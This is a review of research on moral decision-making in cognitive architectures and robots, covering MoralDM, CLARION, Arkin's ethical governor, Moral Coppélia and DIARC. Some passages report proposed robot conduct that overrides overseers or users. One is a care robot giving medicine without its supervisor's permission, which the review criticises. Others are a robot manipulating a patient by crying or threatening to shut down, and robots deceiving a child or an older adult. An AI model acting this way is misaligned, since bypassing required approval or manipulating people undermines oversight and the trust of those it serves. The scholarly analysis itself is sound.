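MoralDM compared each new dilemma with every case in its library, which would take far too long for someone with a lifetime of memories. In *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, Blass and Forbus (2015) replaced this exhaustive search with a model of human memory that quickly checks the cases' contents, selects up to three, and compares only those in detail.

The quick check creates a new difficulty, because the case that most resembles throwing a bomb onto the patio is throwing a guest onto the bomb, and people judge the two differently. Philosophers often explain the difference by the principle of double effect, under which it can be permissible to cause harm as a side effect of preventing a greater harm, but not to use the harm as the means of preventing it. The guest on the patio dies as a side effect, whereas the other plan works only because the guest's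 body covers the bomb.

To get past surface resemblances, Blass and Forbus had the program merge similar cases into generalizations. Each fact in a generalization has a probability equal to the share of the merged cases in which it is true. Suppose the program merges four cases where the harm is a side effect, and only one involves a bomb. The bomb has a probability of 0.25, while the causal structure that all four share has a probability of 1. The program ignores facts below a certain probability when it draws analogies, so as it merges more cases, it stops using the bomb but keeps using the causal structure.

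They tested this on eight dilemmas, in four pairs like the two bomb cases. Each dilemma had the same answer as three of the others and the opposite answer to four, including the other dilemma in its pair. For each dilemma, they built libraries from every combination of the other seven.

When it used generalizations, the program did as well as when it searched every case, and with all seven cases in the library it solved every dilemma. When it used individual cases, its accuracy reached nearly 100% with four cases in the library but fell to 75% with seven. Blass and Forbus explained in supplementary material that a larger library contains more misleading cases, which can fill the program's small retrieved set before the right case appears.

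The program rejected any analogy that implied something known to be false about the new dilemma. On these eight dilemmas, this check ruled out every wrong answer, so the program either answered correctly or gave no answer. Its accuracy scores therefore measure how often it found a usable case, rather than how often it was right when it answered. The original MoralDM, which reached at most 75% on the same dilemmas, could give wrong answers.

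The researchers also gave the new version a justification for each solved case, to imitate a parent who explains the moral of a story. For the bomb on the patio, the justification included the facts that throwing the bomb prevents a bad outcome and that the death is not the means of preventing it. Separate rules worked out the same kinds of facts for each new dilemma.

Blass and Forbus wrote that their program followed the principle of double effect without anyone giving it the principle explicitly. This is true, but its designers had already picked out the difference between means and side effects, along with a few other features, as relevant. The program learned from at most seven examples which combinations of these features go with which answer. Blass and Forbus called the results preliminary and hoped to move on from psychologists' dilemmas to stories such as Aesop's fables.

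### Norms from teachers who may be wrong

Forbus's group used many of the same mechanisms for analogy and reasoning in Companion, its general cognitive architecture. In later work with Companion, Taylor Olson and Forbus considered the danger that an agent that learns norms from people may have a malicious teacher. MoralDM had avoided this danger by using only approved cases.

In 2023 they added moral axioms to a program that learned norms from what people told it. The axioms prohibited certain harms regardless of what anyone said, and the program used deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, to draw conclusions from them. If a teacher told it that hitting people was fine, it could still conclude that hitting was wrong. But it could accept being told that guests should take off their shoes as a local convention, because no axiom applied.

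Olson and Forbus based their test on a questionnaire used in moral development research to check whether someone still judges an act wrong after others have approved of it. They reported that the program could judge moral situations correctly despite hostile training and still learn conventions.

Here the rules protect the learning process, whereas in MoralDM they propose an answer of their own. They protect it only against harms that the axioms cover and the program can recognise. For example, an axiom against harming patients might not stop a teacher who described withholding a patient's medicine as "letting him rest".

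### Drives in CLARION

MoralDM takes a person's protected values as given and works out what follows from them. The cognitive scientist Ron Sun was more interested in the motives behind a judgment. His cognitive architecture, CLARION, gives an agent a set of basic drives. Some are bodily, such as hunger and avoiding danger, and others are social, such as belonging, fairness and caring for others.

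CLARION calculates the strength of a drive from four numbers:

strength = gain × stimulus × deficit + baseline

The stimulus measures how relevant the current situation is to the drive, and the deficit measures how much the agent needs to satisfy it. The gain adjusts the drive's overall importance, and the baseline is its strength without any stimulus. In an invented example, a drive to care for others has a gain of 1, a deficit of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.1. If a distant victim provides a stimulus of 0.4, the drive's strength is 0.3. If the victim is close enough to touch and the stimulus rises to 0.8, the strength rises to 0.5. A difference like this might help explain why people are more reluctant to push someone to their death than to pull a lever with the same result.

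In CLARION, drives influence which goals an agent adopts, and those goals guide its choice of action. The choice also depends on implicit knowledge, which is stored in neural networks and hard to put into words, and explicit knowledge, which takes the form of rules. An agent might have an implicit aversion to pushing people and an explicit rule that saving five lives is better than saving one. CLARION combines both kinds of knowledge, and an agent can also extract explicit rules from what it has learned implicitly.

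Sun argued in 2013 that a model of motivation could connect moral judgment with the rest of the mind. In 2018 he and Shane Bretz compared a motivational model with one based on dual-process theory, which holds that emotion and reasoning compete to produce a moral judgment. They reported that the motivational model accounted for human judgments more accurately, both in the data that had originally supported dual-process theory and in a wider range of findings.

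This test was better than MoralDM's in one respect, because it compared two explanations with each other rather than with chance. Its weakness is that a motivational model has many adjustable settings, including a gain and a baseline for every drive, and researchers can often make such a model fit results it would not have predicted.

### Ordinary reasoning in ICARUS

In 2011, Wayne Iba and Pat Langley worked on moral reasoning in ICARUS, Langley's cognitive architecture. An ICARUS agent uses concepts to recognise situations and skills to pursue goals. In each cycle it works out which concepts apply to what it perceives and selects a skill that suits its current goal. If no skill is suitable, it can try to solve the problem by reasoning backwards from the goal.

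Iba and Langley implemented their view of moral cognition in ICARUS, and the work led them to suggest that morality is a special case of everyday cognition. Wallach and colleagues had made much the same claim for LIDA, a quite different architecture, so both groups agreed that many moral decisions need no special mechanisms.

A running program supports the claim by showing that general mechanisms are enough for at least the cases someone has programmed, but it does not settle whether harder cases need something more. This evidence also differs from MoralDM's scores, because a program can reach a sensible moral decision in a way no human does, and it can reproduce human answers using a rule that merely favors inaction.

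### What agreement with people can establish

When a program gives the same answers as people, this is some evidence that it describes how people judge. The evidence is weaker if other explanations would have predicted the same answers. MoralDM's early scores are weak evidence because doing nothing was nearly always the right answer. The pairs of dilemmas that Blass and Forbus used are harder to pass by accident, since a program with a fixed preference for acting or not acting would get half of the dilemmas wrong.

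The scores also leave out most of what the participants did. MoralDM received the same credit for matching a choice made by a narrow majority as for matching one made by almost everyone. Researchers would learn much more about how people think from a model that predicted how many people would choose each option, how long they would take and which changes to the story would alter their answers.

Even a perfect model of human judgment would not show that the judgments were right. Dehghani and colleagues' vocabulary makes this easy to miss, because they defined a correct decision as the one most participants made but also wrote that closer analogies were more likely to give "the correct moral one". In the Iranian results, MoralDM leaves the convoy alone with one set of rules and redirects it with another. Each decision matches that of most of the people the model is meant to represent, but this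 does not establish whether the convoy should be redirected.

Some researchers have hoped that the science of moral judgment could help answer such questions, for example by exposing unreliable intuitions. Bruni, Mameli and Rini called them "neuromoral theorists" and argued against their claims in *The Science of Morality and Its Normative Implications*. Even if the science can help, a match score contributes little, because it measures how closely a program follows people's intuitions, including any that are mistaken.

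The computer scientist Conitzer (2017) listed a related concern that machines that learn morality from human answers will, at best, reach the current human level. He added that they might still do better than any individual, because when many people answer, the majority can outvote one person's errors. But voting doesn't correct mistakes that most people share, such as caring less about victims they cannot see.

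Conitzer also asked what a machine should do when it predicts that people will disagree. He and his colleagues were studying how to combine many people's views on questions such as how many gallons of petrol are as bad for society as one bag of landfill rubbish. Protected values would be a problem for this method, since someone who holds one may refuse to name a number.

Blass and Forbus responded to disagreement differently, proposing that a machine should follow its owner's norms. They imagined a self-driving car approaching a narrow bridge when a child runs out in front of it. The car can hit the child or drive off a cliff and kill its passenger. They thought two decent people might want different things here, and that passengers rather than engineers should decide how their cars act.

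This has some merit, because people would reasonably object to an engineer deciding in advance that they must die. But the child has as much at stake as the passenger and no say in how the car is set up. Blass and Forbus also made an exception for criminals and psychopaths, who should not be able to program machines to advance their own interests at others' expense. The exception is sensible, but it requires a standard for deciding whose norms a machine may adopt, and that standard cannot be agreement with the owner.

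A program that judges well may also fail to act well. People often do things they believe are wrong and feel guilty afterwards, so a good model of their judgments could be a poor model of their conduct. In a machine, the gap arises because a written dilemma supplies facts and options that the machine would have to work out for itself when acting. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision Making* (2011) appeared in a book's section on approaches to machine ethics, although MoralDM modelled how people answer written dilemmas. Each dilemma specified who would die, how many and by what cause, and gave MoralDM two options.

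A robot carer would have to work all this out for itself, and might need to think of an option nobody had offered it. If two patients called out at once, for example, it could press the alarm so that a nurse could go to one while it helped the other.

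## Moral decisions in robot and agent architectures, 2007–2019

MoralDM chose between options that a person had written down. A robot's controller generates its options, so roboticists had to decide where in the robot's decision moral rules should take effect. Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who worked first on military robots, designed an ethical governor that checks an action after the ordinary controller has proposed it and before the robot carries it out. Other groups tried to make moral considerations influence which action the robot would propose.

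### The ethical governor

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, described the governor as largely a "bolt-on" component. They named it after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. The robot's reactive controller is the fast part of the system. The rules are prohibitions and obligations that the designers take from the laws of war and the rules of engagement for a particular mission.

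When the controller proposes to fire a weapon, the governor turns sensor readings and mission data into logical statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark." It first checks its prohibitions and suppresses the attack if it would break any of them. It then checks that at least one obligation requires the attack. If so, it searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with as little harm to civilians as possible. If the harm would still be too great for the importance of the target, the robot does not fire. After a refusal, the governor reports the reason to the robot's planning system and the human operator so that they can plan again.

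When the parts conflict, a prohibition always overrides an obligation, and the program compares consequences only among attacks that the rules already allow.

Arkin's group tested the governor on a simulated unmanned aircraft. In one scenario, enemy soldiers are attending a funeral in a cemetery inside a zone where the aircraft may attack. The controller proposes an attack because the researchers had set it to attack every enemy it identified. The governor stops the attack because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In another scenario, an enemy convoy is close to a hospital and an apartment building. The governor finds a release position from which the bomb should damage neither building, although the people in a nearby taxi might still die.

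These runs show that the program could apply its rules as its designers intended. Arkin and colleagues assumed that a robot could reliably tell soldiers from civilians, which they acknowledged existing technology could not do in most situations. If the robot mistook farmers for soldiers, the governor would apply its rules correctly but base its decision on false information.

Arkin intended the governor to work alongside other measures. An abstract of his design, quoted in FoAM's *robot ethics*, also recommends building ethical constraints into the robot's behaviour from the start and advising operators about who is responsible for using it. He also wanted the design to work outside the military, and told the robotics website Robohub that his group had developed an "intervening" governor for health care. According to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), Shim and Arkin evaluated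 this version in 2017 for robots that assist the carers of people with Parkinson's disease. The robot could put the patient's safety ahead of its other obligations and generate actions when several things needed a response. Arkin knew less about what became of the military version, telling the technology writer Paul Hyman that after handing in such a project "you get little or no feedback".

### A variable called guilt

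The same group simulated a second component, the ethical adaptor, which uses a variable called guilt to restrict the robot after it has caused unexpected harm. Arkin and colleagues explained that the word refers only to the variable's value and does not imply that the robot feels anything.

After each attack, the robot compares the damage with its own prediction. If the damage is significantly worse than it predicted, the adaptor increases the variable by:

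guilt = *a* × (*b* − *t*)

Here *b* measures how bad the outcome was, *t* is the robot's threshold, and *a* is a scaling factor that is lower for more important missions. To calculate *b*, the adaptor adds 1 for each civilian death, 50 for each level by which civilian deaths exceeded what the mission allowed, and 25 for each level of excess damage to buildings. Any friendly casualty sets guilt to its maximum.

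In the main simulation, the robot drops a bomb and predicts no harm to civilians. The bomb kills two and badly damages a building. With *a* at 0.75 and no threshold subtracted, the increase is:

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

This exceeds the limit for the robot's most destructive bombs, so the adaptor disables them. The robot then attacks a second target with a missile, which kills more civilians than the robot predicted. Guilt reaches its maximum of 100, and the adaptor disables every weapon. The robot can still do reconnaissance. Guilt never falls during a mission, so only a human override can restore the weapons before the robot returns for review.

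The designers chose all these numbers arbitrarily, to demonstrate the mechanism. Even so, the formula is questionable because it makes guilt depend much more on surprise than on harm. The same two deaths would have added at most 1.5 to the robot's guilt if the robot had predicted them and the mission had allowed them. The adaptor also acts only after people have died. The design included a review in which the robot's mistakes could lead to new prohibitions for later missions, but the group had not implemented it.

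### Weighing duties in medical cases

In Amsterdam, Matthijs Pontier and Johan Hoorn built a program that uses moral duties to help score every option. They presented it in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do* (2012) as a first attempt to combine bottom-up and top-down approaches.

The program uses three duties from medical ethics: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm (non-maleficence) and to do good (beneficence). Each action receives a value from −1 to 1 for how well it serves each duty, and the program calculates:

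morality = 1 × autonomy + 0.74 × non-maleficence + 0.52 × beneficence

If an action has the highest possible value for autonomy, an extra rule adds 2 to its score. This should ensure that the program never challenges a fully autonomous decision.

Pontier and Hoorn tested the program on six cases that the ethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock had analysed in 1989. In each, a patient refuses treatment, and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The scores below follow from the formula and the extra rule. They differ from the published scores by up to 0.04, which changes none of the answers.

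| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept |
|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, from an irrational fear of medicine | 0.76 | −0.76 |
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-standing religious beliefs | 0.76 | 1.74 |
| An antibiotic that would prevent minor complications, because of the same kind of beliefs | 0.13 | 2.37 |
| A medicine that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | −0.24 | 0.24 |
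| Chemotherapy that would give a few more months of life, because he is convinced he has no cancer | 0.13 | −0.13 |
| Simple surgery to remove a large facial growth, because he is resigned to being an outcast | 0.02 | −0.02 |

The action with the higher score is the one the ethicists recommended in all six cases.

Only the second case needs the extra rule. Without it, accepting the refusal would score −0.26, and the program would try again. Pontier and Hoorn mentioned an earlier argument that simple weights cannot express how moral duties relate to one another, and the arithmetic supports it. If the weight for autonomy is 1, the chemotherapy case requires the other two weights to total more than 1. Without the extra rule, the second case requires them to total less than 0.75, so no set of weights could satisfy both cases.

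The rule solves this problem, but the program's decision can now depend on a tiny difference in the autonomy score. A patient whose refusal scored 0.99 for autonomy would not receive the extra 2 points, and the program would press him to take the antibiotic. Pontier and Hoorn took these values from the ethicists' analysis rather than having the program work them out. They questioned the value in the second case, because pressure from a religious leader might make the patient's decision less than fully autonomous.

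The six correct answers show that this method can reproduce the ethicists' judgments. They are weaker evidence that it would handle a new case, because Pontier and Hoorn added the rule to fit one of the six. Some answers are also fragile. In the facial-growth case, the program would stop preferring to try again if the weight for beneficence fell to 0.5.

Pontier and Hoorn called the program's structure bottom-up because it connects actions to duties in a network. But they set the weights by hand and the program did not learn, so it had no separate fast part. They planned to add one by connecting the program to Silicon Coppélia, their existing model of emotional decision making.

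### Adding emotion to the score

In *Moral Coppélia*, Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues described the combined system. It scores each action as follows:

expected satisfaction = *w*₁ × morality + *w*₂ × expected utility + *w*₃ × expected emotional state

Expected utility measures how well the action serves the agent's own goals. The third term is high if the action is expected to bring the agent's simulated emotions close to the levels its designers want. When the three terms favor different actions, the weights determine which one the agent chooses.

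This allowed the program to give different answers to two dilemmas with the same number of lives at stake. In the trolley dilemma, someone can save five people by switching a runaway trolley to a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a stranger into the trolley's path. Most people would pull the switch but not push the stranger. Pontier and colleagues attributed the difference to an emotional response to a victim standing close by.

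In an invented example, morality and emotional state each have a weight of 0.5, and utility is left out. In both dilemmas, doing nothing scores 0.5 for morality and 0.7 for emotional state, for a total of 0.6. Acting scores 0.8 for morality in both. If pulling the switch scores 0.6 for emotional state, its total is 0.7, so the agent pulls the switch. If pushing the stranger scores 0.2 for emotional state, its total is 0.5, so the agent does nothing.

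A designer can therefore adjust the influence of emotion to suit the application. In their 2012 paper, Pontier and Hoorn proposed that moral reasoning should always be decisive in a program that gives medical advice, but might count for a bit less in a companion robot. They thought a morally perfect character might even be boring in entertainment. Giving morality less weight is much harder to justify in a companion robot that also manages a patient's medicine.

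The later system also divided autonomy into two parts. Negative autonomy means freedom from interference and combines physical integrity, mental integrity and privacy. Positive autonomy means the ability to make a considered choice, and the program calculates it by multiplying values for information, cognitive functioning and reflection. It then multiplies the two parts, so a patient with no information or no freedom from interference counts as having no autonomy. Pontier and colleagues reported that the program's decisions agreed with the verdicts of Dutch health judges, who sometimes allowed short-term coercion to restore a patient's ability to choose later. The division makes the program's assumptions easier to inspect, but someone or something still has to estimate how well a patient has reflected.

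In its most demanding test, the group asked 153 people how likely they would be to make a criminal choice in each of four scenarios. It also measured how risky each choice seemed to the participants, how bad they felt about it, and how honest and humble they were. The researchers fitted the model to data from half of the participants and used it to predict the choices of the other half. The full model predicted these choices better than versions that used only the moral, rational or emotional part. *Moral Coppélia* calls the prediction error "relatively low" but gives no figure.

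This is better evidence than the six medical cases, but the test measured how well the program predicted when people would do wrong. It supports including emotion in a model of human behaviour but gives no reason to let emotion overrule a robot's duties.

José-Antonio Cervantes and colleagues in Guadalajara developed another agent model based on human thinking and returned to it in 2016. *A biologically inspired computational model of Moral Decision Making for autonomous agents* (Cervantes, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) starts from the common practice in artificial intelligence of programming theories of human cognition from psychology and neuroscience into an agent's architecture.

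### A care robot that cannot reach its supervisor

DIARC is a robot architecture from Matthias Scheutz's laboratory at Tufts University. In *Think and Do the Right Thing* (2014), Scheutz and Malle argued that robots like those built on DIARC need explicit moral abilities, using a care robot as their main example.

A robot looks after a largely immobile patient at home. It must keep the patient's pain as low as possible and get permission from a remote supervisor before giving any medicine. The patient is in terrible pain and asks for relief. The robot knows that the medicine is appropriate and would cause no side effects, but it cannot reach the supervisor, perhaps because the wireless connection is down.

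Scheutz and Malle wrote this out in deontic logic, where O means "it is obligatory that":

1. If the robot has no permission, then O(do not give the medicine).
2. If the patient is in pain, then O(give the medicine).
3. The robot has no permission.
4. The patient is in pain.

Together, 1 and 3 imply that the robot must not give the medicine, but 2 and 4 imply that it must. It cannot do both, so the rules leave it no acceptable action.

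Scheutz and Malle suggested that a robot unable to obtain permission to give medicine might use Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can". The robot has a duty to obtain permission only if obtaining it is possible, so the robot can drop this duty when it is not. They thought it could then also drop the rule against giving medicine without permission, and keep a record of its reasoning to justify the decision to the supervisor.

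The first step is reasonable, but the second doesn't follow from it. The robot can't obtain permission, but it can still obey the prohibition by withholding the medicine. To justify breaking the rule, it needs a further reason, such as that the rule exists to prevent dangerous doses and this dose is safe. That reason is easy to give in the example because the robot is assumed to know the medicine is harmless. A real robot might be wrong about that, which is presumably why it has a supervisor.

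Scheutz and Malle had begun to change the part of DIARC that carries out scripts, the sequences of actions that lead to a goal. In the modified version, each script has a list of forbidden actions, which the program checks before each step. If the step is forbidden, the program looks for a permitted alternative and may request a new plan from the robot's planner. If it finds no permitted option, it consults a moral reasoner about whether to make an exception. If the reasoner recommends one, the robot performs the action, but the action stays on the forbidden list. Otherwise the script fails.

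The quick part here is an ordinary script, and the list supplies the rules. But the outcome for the patient in pain depends on the moral reasoner, and Scheutz and Malle wrote that the program would consult it "if present". Without one, the script would fail and the patient would get no medicine.

A second change let designers forbid outcomes as well as actions. It is easier to forbid a state in which the patient is dehydrated than to list everything that might cause dehydration. But the robot then has to work out whether an apparently harmless state implies a forbidden one, and this reasoning might never finish. Scheutz and Malle did not yet know how best to limit this reasoning. They called the changes "very first steps" and reported no test of them.

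### The 2016 plan for DIARC

Jason Wilson, also at Tufts, planned to add more kinds of moral influence to the same architecture. His *Robot Assistance in Medication Management Tasks* (2016) described a robot called SAM that reminds a woman called Patty to take her medicine. One day she is distressed and refuses. SAM could try to manipulate her, for example by crying or threatening to shut down. It could also force her to take the medicine, try to reason with her, or listen and express concern.

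Under Wilson's plan, four influences would help the robot choose an action. Prohibitions would block some actions completely, as in Arkin's governor. Social norms would suggest actions that suit the situation. Analogy, which MoralDM used to compare dilemmas, would let the robot repeat an action it had learned in a similar context. The robot would also estimate the expected benefit of each action and adjust it for empathy.

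To calculate this benefit, the robot would simulate the states an action leads to and add up their utilities. It would multiply the utility of anything used as a means to the goal, so that harming someone deliberately counts for more than harming them as a side effect. In an invented example, taking the medicine is worth 10 and forcing Patty to take it is worth −6, for a total of 4. Because force is the means of getting her to take it, a multiplier of 2 changes the harm to −12 and the total to −2. An empathy multiplier would then adjust the utilities. In Wilson's account, a prohibition rules out manipulation, and expressing concern may score higher than reasoning with Patty because it builds trust for later.

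The plan specifies that prohibitions override everything else but does not rank the other three. If a social norm favoured leaving Patty alone while analogy favoured reminding her again, the robot would need another way to decide.

Wilson and Scheutz had tried the empathy calculation on trolley problems, and Wilson reported that its ratings correlated highly with human decisions. This is little evidence of how it would perform with Patty, whose life is not at stake in a single choice and who will need her medicine again tomorrow. The next steps were to test the model against new human data and then on the robot. Wilson was also consulting occupational therapists, psychologists and people with Parkinson's disease in focus groups.

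It is hard to count how many moral machines researchers had built, because some were only plans. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, found 49 papers on 48 ethical machines, but they included designs described in enough detail to implement as well as systems that had run.

### A final check compared with influence throughout

In the case of the patient waiting for pain relief, a governor with a rule against giving medicine without permission would stop the robot however severe the pain became. The governor could report the refusal and ask for a new plan, but it could allow the medicine only if a designer had already written an exception for a broken connection.

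With a weighted score like Pontier and Hoorn's, the patient's pain would count from the beginning. Severe pain could outweigh the lack of permission, and the robot might consider moving the patient to a more comfortable position if that scored well. But if the patient had already taken the maximum dose, enough pain could still make another dose score higher than waiting. An inspector would have to calculate the scores for many cases to find out when a set of weights permits an overdose.

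DIARC's designers wanted the robot to follow some absolute rules, such as never manipulating Patty, and to weigh everything else. This is probably the most sensible arrangement for a robot carer, since absolute rules can limit the damage from badly chosen weights. But the designers still have to decide which rules are absolute. An absolute requirement for permission leaves the patient in pain, but without one the robot has to judge when it can skip a supervisor's approval.

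A final check on a robot's actions and a more general influence on its decisions also overlap in practice. Arkin's governor sends refused actions back for replanning, so it can affect what the robot does next. DIARC checks each step of a script, so a refusal can change the plan before the robot finishes it.

### Letting emotions choose the ethical theory

In *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI*, Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019) proposed giving emotion a much larger role than it had in the ethical adaptor. They described a three-year project on robots that could use several ethical theories. They planned to include utilitarianism, Kant's theory and W. D. Ross's theory of duties, in which a more pressing duty can override another.

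They planned to give the robot a store of cases instead of programming each theory directly. Each case would contain a situation and the action that each theory recommends. In a new situation, the robot would find a similar case and adapt its recommendations. If they conflicted, an arbiter would choose between them, influenced by the context and by the "moral emotions" of the robot and the people involved. The robot's emotions would again be numbers. The formula for empathy has the same form as the one for guilt, with a scaling factor, a measure of the situation and a threshold.

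In one test situation, a robot playing a board game might lose on purpose to cheer up a frustrated child. In the other, a robot teaching an older adult to sort pills might use deception to keep the person from getting frustrated and giving up. A Kantian would object to both deceptions, while a utilitarian might accept the first but worry about the second, because a mistake with pills can be fatal.

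Arkin and colleagues did not specify which emotions would favour which theory, though this is the most important part of the design. If a child's frustration makes the arbiter prefer utilitarianism, and utilitarianism then permits the robot to cheat in the child's favour, the frustration has in effect determined the action. Kant's theory would influence the action only when nobody was upset enough to make the arbiter set it aside. The proposal would be easier to defend if emotions helped the robot notice facts that matter to every theory, such as how badly the child is taking the defeat.

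The group planned to compare the robot's choices with those of ordinary people and ethics experts, and to use three kinds of humanoid robot. By 2022 they had surveyed 100 members of the public and 22 ethics experts, as Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) reported in *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*. The experts answered separately for each of five theories, which now included virtue ethics and the ethics of care but not Ross's duties.

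The researchers compared how acceptable it was to deceive the child and the older adult. When each had made only one mistake and was frustrated, the difference was statistically significant for one theory, the ethics of care (*p* = 0.031). When the child had lost five games in a row and the adult had sorted half the pills incorrectly, it was significant for the public's answers and for every theory except social justice. In these cases, deception was less acceptable in the pill task.

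The result fits the idea that people are more cautious when mistakes are dangerous, but the situations also differ in the person's age and the kind of deception. The expert samples were also small. The p-value for the ethics of care, 0.03125, is what the test gives when six experts would deceive only the child and none only the adult. Chen and colleagues excluded "uncertain" answers, which made up 22% of the experts' answers about the pills and 38% about the game.

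Comparing the theories' recommendations in the same situation would have been more useful for the architecture, because the arbiter is needed only when those recommendations conflict. The surveys also did not test whether a person's emotions are a good guide to which theory should prevail. Chen and colleagues described the architecture as still in development.

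## Why work on these architectures slowed after 2015

After 2015, work slowed on the original LIDA project, which was to build a general agent in which learned reactions and explicit rules contribute to the same decision. Other research on moral decisions in cognitive architectures continued. Arkin's group was still surveying people for its architecture in 2022, and in 2023 Forbus's group tested a way to protect a program from teachers with bad norms.

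The best-supported explanation is that nobody had programmed LIDA's deliberation, so nobody could test or improve the moral design that depended on it. Other difficulties, most of them well documented, probably also made the project less attractive. Researchers rarely publish their reasons for leaving a project, so how much each difficulty mattered is largely inference.

### How far the work slowed

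Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed 49 papers, one of which described two programs, making 50 entries. In their written descriptions, they grouped 31 entries as top-down, 7 as bottom-up and 12 as hybrid. Thirty entries date from 1994 to 2015 and 20 from 2016 to 2018, so researchers were publishing work on moral machines at a faster rate. But 11 of the 12 hybrids come from the earlier period. The only later one is a 2017 model by Yilmaz and colleagues, which tries to make conflicting interests and values cohere.

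These numbers are small, and some of the classifications are debatable. The survey's text describes Pontier and Hoorn's program as top-down, but one of its tables lists it as a hybrid. GenEth, a program that derives ethical principles from solved cases, counts as a 2014 system although the paper cited for it appeared in 2018. Tolmeijer and colleagues also kept only one paper when an author had described similar systems several times, so the count can miss a team that kept improving the same program. Reclassifying one or two systems would still leave most of the hybrids in the earlier period.

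Tolmeijer and colleagues reported no evidence of an increase in hybrids, but by "hybrids" they meant programs that combine ethical theories, such as one based on duties and one based on utility. A program can do that using only hand-written rules.

*How suited are cognitive architectures for implementing moral reasoning?* (Hajdas, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, reviewed nine moral systems that used a cognitive architecture or something similar. Six appeared after 2015. A 2017 system used Soar to help a home robot decide whether to obey a family member's request for food, refuse it or suggest something else. A 2021 system used DIARC to control a robot that checked social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic. The robot entered rooms to photograph the people inside, but it refused to do this in a bathroom and could explain why.

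The most recent system, which Bello and Bridewell built in 2024 with an architecture called ARCADIA, is about self-control. An agent carrying a green key back to its base comes across a yellow key that it would be wrong to take. It succeeds if it leaves the yellow key and delivers the green one. This resembles the employee's temptation to copy Photoshop in LIDA's design. The program ran, but Bello and Bridewell had hard-coded the conflict between the two actions, whereas a LIDA agent was supposed to discover such a conflict by recalling a rule.

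None of the six later systems used LIDA, and all nine systems reviewed used different architectures, which Hajdas took as a sign of a fragmented field. That may overstate the problem, since researchers had worked on moral decisions in DIARC in 2014, 2016 and 2021. One student did the whole review for the thesis in ten weeks, searched for only three architectures by name (ACT-R, Soar and LIDA) and excluded systems that used neural networks. MoralDM and ICARUS are not among the nine. The thesis is good evidence that some lines of work continued, but it can't establish how many.

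### The main systems compared

In the table below, the "fast part" is whatever proposes or selects an action without comparing reasons at length.

| System | Fast part | Rule part | Did both run together? | Largest test described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIDA (CareBot) | Single-cycle choice | Rules recalled during deliberation | No, only the fast part ran | A simulated care home, with no success rate |
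| MoralDM | None; it compared earlier cases | Rules about protected values | Rules and cases did | 16 different written dilemmas |
| ICARUS | Skills that suit the situation | Reasoning backwards from a goal | Yes, as general mechanisms | Demonstration cases |
| CLARION | Drives and implicit knowledge | Explicit rules | Yes | Two models compared with human moral ratings and response speeds |
| Ethical governor | Reactive controller | Prohibitions and obligations | Yes, in simulation | Simulated aircraft missions |
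| Moral Coppélia | Simulated emotions | Weighted duties | Yes | Choices of 153 people |
| DIARC | Scripts for ordinary tasks | Forbidden actions and local norms | Yes, by 2021 | One robot in a social-distancing scenario |

Most of these systems ran both parts, but the fast part often contributed little to the moral decision. In the governor, for example, moral decisions came from the rules rather than the controller. LIDA's design gave learned reactions and rules more ways to influence each other than most of the other designs did, but it is the only system in the table whose two parts never ran together.

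### Deliberation that nobody had programmed

By 2015 LIDA had no working deliberation, emotions or alarms, which held up research on almost every question the 2010 design had raised. To test whether a shrinking timer lets bad proposals through, a researcher would first have had to program the proposers, the objectors and the timer. By contrast, Pontier and Hoorn could test an idea about autonomy by changing one weight and rerunning their six cases.

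The unfinished parts also depended on one another. An objector was supposed to get its strength from learned feelings, so a team that programmed only the deliberation would have had to set those strengths by hand. The result would have been a more complicated version of Pontier and Hoorn's weighted score, with little evidence that the added complexity improved its decisions.

The missing parts are documented, and it is reasonable to infer that they discouraged other researchers. Hajdas suggests that cognitive architectures are hard to learn, and that this may be why many designers simply forbid certain actions rather than attempt more sophisticated moral reasoning. But IDA already had working code for deliberation, so the obstacle to building the same kind of deliberation into LIDA was probably the amount of work.

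This explanation doesn't apply to MoralDM or the governor, since all their main parts ran. Their designers had chosen problems small enough to finish.

### Knowledge written by hand

Most moral programs needed a person to prepare each problem. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that only 27% of the systems they surveyed processed their input automatically. For the others, a person had to do at least part of the processing. MoralDM's designers, for example, rewrote dilemmas in short sentences.

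The programs' possible actions were often just as limited. In a social simulation that used an architecture called eBICA, each agent could hit, yield to, greet or ignore another agent. According to Hajdas, only one of the nine systems, MONE, changed its moral behaviour through learning. MONE, a model of the brain processes behind moral learning, dealt only with stealing. In it, an agent learned not to take other people's apples.

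When designers write the knowledge by hand, each project has to start almost from the beginning. A list of sugary foods that might help CareBot would be useless for Arkin's aircraft. Madl and Franklin kept this work manageable by limiting their robot to a single job, but a designer who needs only one job done may not need a general architecture. Hajdas made a related criticism of the artificial agents in the review, many of which did no better than existing programs without a cognitive architecture.

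The amount of manual work is well documented, but the claim that it slowed research is an inference. It can't fully explain the slowdown, because IDA's builders faced the same problem and finished their program. They had a definite job to encode and could ask the Navy's detailers how to do it. A designer who wants a robot to treat patients well has no equally authoritative group to consult.

### No shared test and no agreed answers

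Over half of the systems that Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. About half of the rest used formal proofs, which can establish that a program follows its specification but not that the specification is morally good. They found no benchmark for the field and few datasets for building or testing systems.

It was not always clear whether a system had been tested. Tolmeijer and colleagues classed CareBot as tested against laws, while Hajdas found no evaluation beyond the simulation. They probably differed because Madl and Franklin had proposed deriving moral tests from legal cases but reported no results from them.

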